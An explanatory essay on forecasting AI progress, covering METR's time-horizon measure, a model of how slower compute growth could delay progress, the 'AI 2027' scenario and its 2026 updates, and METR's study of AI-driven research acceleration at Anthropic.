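Nobody can check a forecast of human-level AI until the date arrives, so it helps to have a measure of progress in the meantime. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Their measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

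Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes. A forecast of when AI will do "month-long tasks" therefore means little unless it states a success rate.

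### Why slower compute growth could mean slower progress

The simplest forecast assumes that AI time horizons will keep doubling every seven months. But compute also grew quickly while that trend was being set, and if compute growth caused the improvement, a slowdown in compute would slow the improvement too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much.

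They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that researchers improve *A* by running experiments, and that the limit on this work is compute for experiments, *E*, rather than the number or speed of the researchers. Finally, ideas may get harder to find as methods improve. In symbols:

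growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose *E* grows steadily. If *A* lags behind, the right-hand side rises and progress speeds up. If *A* gets too far ahead, progress slows down. *A* therefore settles at the pace that keeps the two sides in balance:

growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*

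Next, let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since effective compute is *A* × *C*, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*)

If developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as the total. Substituting the earlier result for *A* gives:

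growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, that could happen only if γ was constant. If γ stays constant, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues give values of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which make the multiplier roughly 0.89. If R&D compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would double about every seven months, close to the observed trend. If compute only doubled each year, the time horizon would take nearly 14 months to double.

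The researchers tested one part of the argument on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods, so *A* stays fixed while *C* changes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% with a further adjustment for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and training data. However, the line flattened a little at the top, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

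### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues forecast dates using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted the dollars into FLOP by assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Falling prices make compute grow faster than spending. For example, if spending doubles in a year and the price per FLOP falls by 30%, compute almost triples.

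On this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% time horizon starts much shorter, so more of its growth happens after compute slows.

These dates are mainly illustrative, because OpenAI's plans have changed since 2025. They may also be too early, even if the projection is right. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their test, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

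A forecast can go badly wrong even without a sudden slowdown. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and counts a month of work as 167 hours. It assumes that fourfold yearly growth in compute corresponds to a doubling time of seven months, and applies the proportional rule to other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Time horizon doubles every | Years to one-month tasks at 50% reliability | Years to one-month tasks at 80% reliability |
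|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6.0 months | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 4× | 7.0 months | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3× | 8.8 months | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2.5× | 10.6 months | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2× | 14.0 months | 6.0 | 10.0 |

If a forecaster expected compute to grow fourfold but it grew only 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, the forecast would be a year and a half too early at 50% reliability and two and a half years too early at 80%.

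### How "AI 2027" uses compute

"AI 2027" is an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). The project's compute forecast estimates how many chips the leading company will have and how it will use them. The company can use chips to train larger models, run experiments, or run AI systems that do research. Using them to run AI research systems creates a feedback loop, because better systems find better methods, which produce better systems.

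The loop starts slowly and speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, so the date when AI can fully automate coding matters. The project calls an AI that can do this an Automated Coder, and defines it as one so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

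METR (2026) criticized this use of its measure. Its tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others, so it is unclear what a time horizon of several years would mean. METR also warned that the model was very sensitive to whether each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time. The 80% time horizon would then go from 27 minutes to a month in about three and a half years instead of five, and it would become infinite within six years. There is little data on whether doublings are shortening in this way.

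A physicist who writes as titotal objected to the whole approach and thought the AI 2027 timelines model lacked a strong theoretical basis and had not been tested well against data. AI Futures Project quotes this criticism in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and replies that it had never asked people to trust the model completely.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

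By August 2026 the forecasters had found a measure they preferred to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI speeds up software engineers, which they call uplift. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2×, thought an Automated Coder would provide 20×, and expected the amount above 1× to double every five months:

months = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

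That gives May 2028. His overall median, which included other evidence, was November 2027, while Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The two forecasters work on the same model, so a gap of more than two years suggests that its forecasts are imprecise.

### The November 2026 update

In November METR reported on its eleven-week study of AI development at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

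In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. One way to get that number is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

They then kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median of these futures, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather rely on such AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the forecast date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

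In the update, every forecaster now expects this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at nearly everything. They moved their forecasts earlier because new evidence suggested that the feedback loop was already strong, not because they expected many more chips.

### Is compute the only limit?

Whitfill and colleagues state that their assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without more chips. If compute for experiments is the only limit on research, adding AI researchers would not speed it up. The AI Futures Project's model also includes limits on experiments, but in that model more research labor still produces more progress.

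METR's findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption that only compute matters. Under the proportional rule, doubling the growth rate of capability requires doubling the growth rate of compute, for example from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the faster capability growth.

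Compute for experiments could still have contributed. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But even if it had previously grown fourfold, progress under the rule would be only 16% faster. Some of that spending also paid for the AI assistants, so "software-driven" progress uses a lot of chips too.

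In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not contribute to its study, estimated that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from better methods, which must then improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers' work and experiments matter about equally, doing this without more experiments takes roughly the square of that increase, or six to nine times as much work. She raised this to about ten times to allow for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find.

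Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the gain was twelvefold, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Someone who finishes one part of the job twelve times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, colleagues or decisions.

The appendix to the compute model offers a partial compromise by adding human researchers as an input. In that version, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year for long enough, time horizons would grow about 55% faster under the same equation and values, with compute still growing fourfold a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI counts as additional researchers.

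OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. This suggests that compute isn't the only thing limiting their research, though the respondents didn't actually have to give any up.

The case for rapid acceleration has weaknesses too. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help others go faster. Even if he is right, outsiders have to take the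 80% figure largely on trust.

The measured acceleration also comes from one company, Anthropic, and from an index of tasks that are easy to check. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump, and that the case for continuing acceleration depends on the unreleased models. He found the report unsurprising, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

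### What time horizons have done so far

Time horizons began growing faster well before METR's study of Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay on METR's early 2026 data, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Under the proportional rule, tenfold growth would require compute to grow about thirteenfold a year, but OpenAI's fleet was growing only fourfold.

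This early acceleration doesn't support the AI Futures Project's view either, because AI was still contributing little to research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers had found a new way to use reinforcement learning, and they could increase the compute for it very quickly because they were starting from a small base. The essay predicted that growth in time horizons would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

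Part of the rise may also have been easier to achieve than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who projects growth on the shorter tasks onto longer ones will be too optimistic.

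In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in "AI 2027". By November, they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These judgments are compatible because the August comparison covered progress more broadly, while the November one relied on METR's new estimate for Anthropic. The scenario could have overestimated progress over the past year while underestimating the speed of the feedback loop.

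AI does worse on work inside companies than on METR's tests. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on this work was probably no more than a few hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours on METR's tasks a year earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that both METR's trend and "AI 2027" greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either implies.

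OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. Its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October. At those lower success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as the original trend.

AI lags on the tasks that matter most to the feedback loop. METR's latest tests include much longer and more open-ended work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast but becoming more difficult to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that writes code well but chooses poor research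 projects could speed up experiments without replacing the people who decide which ones to run.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The next year should help show which is happening. OpenAI's projected slowdown in compute doesn't begin until about 2028, so under the proportional rule, time horizons should keep growing at roughly their long-term pace through 2027. The AI Futures Project expects much faster growth, starting before any chip shortage could stop it.
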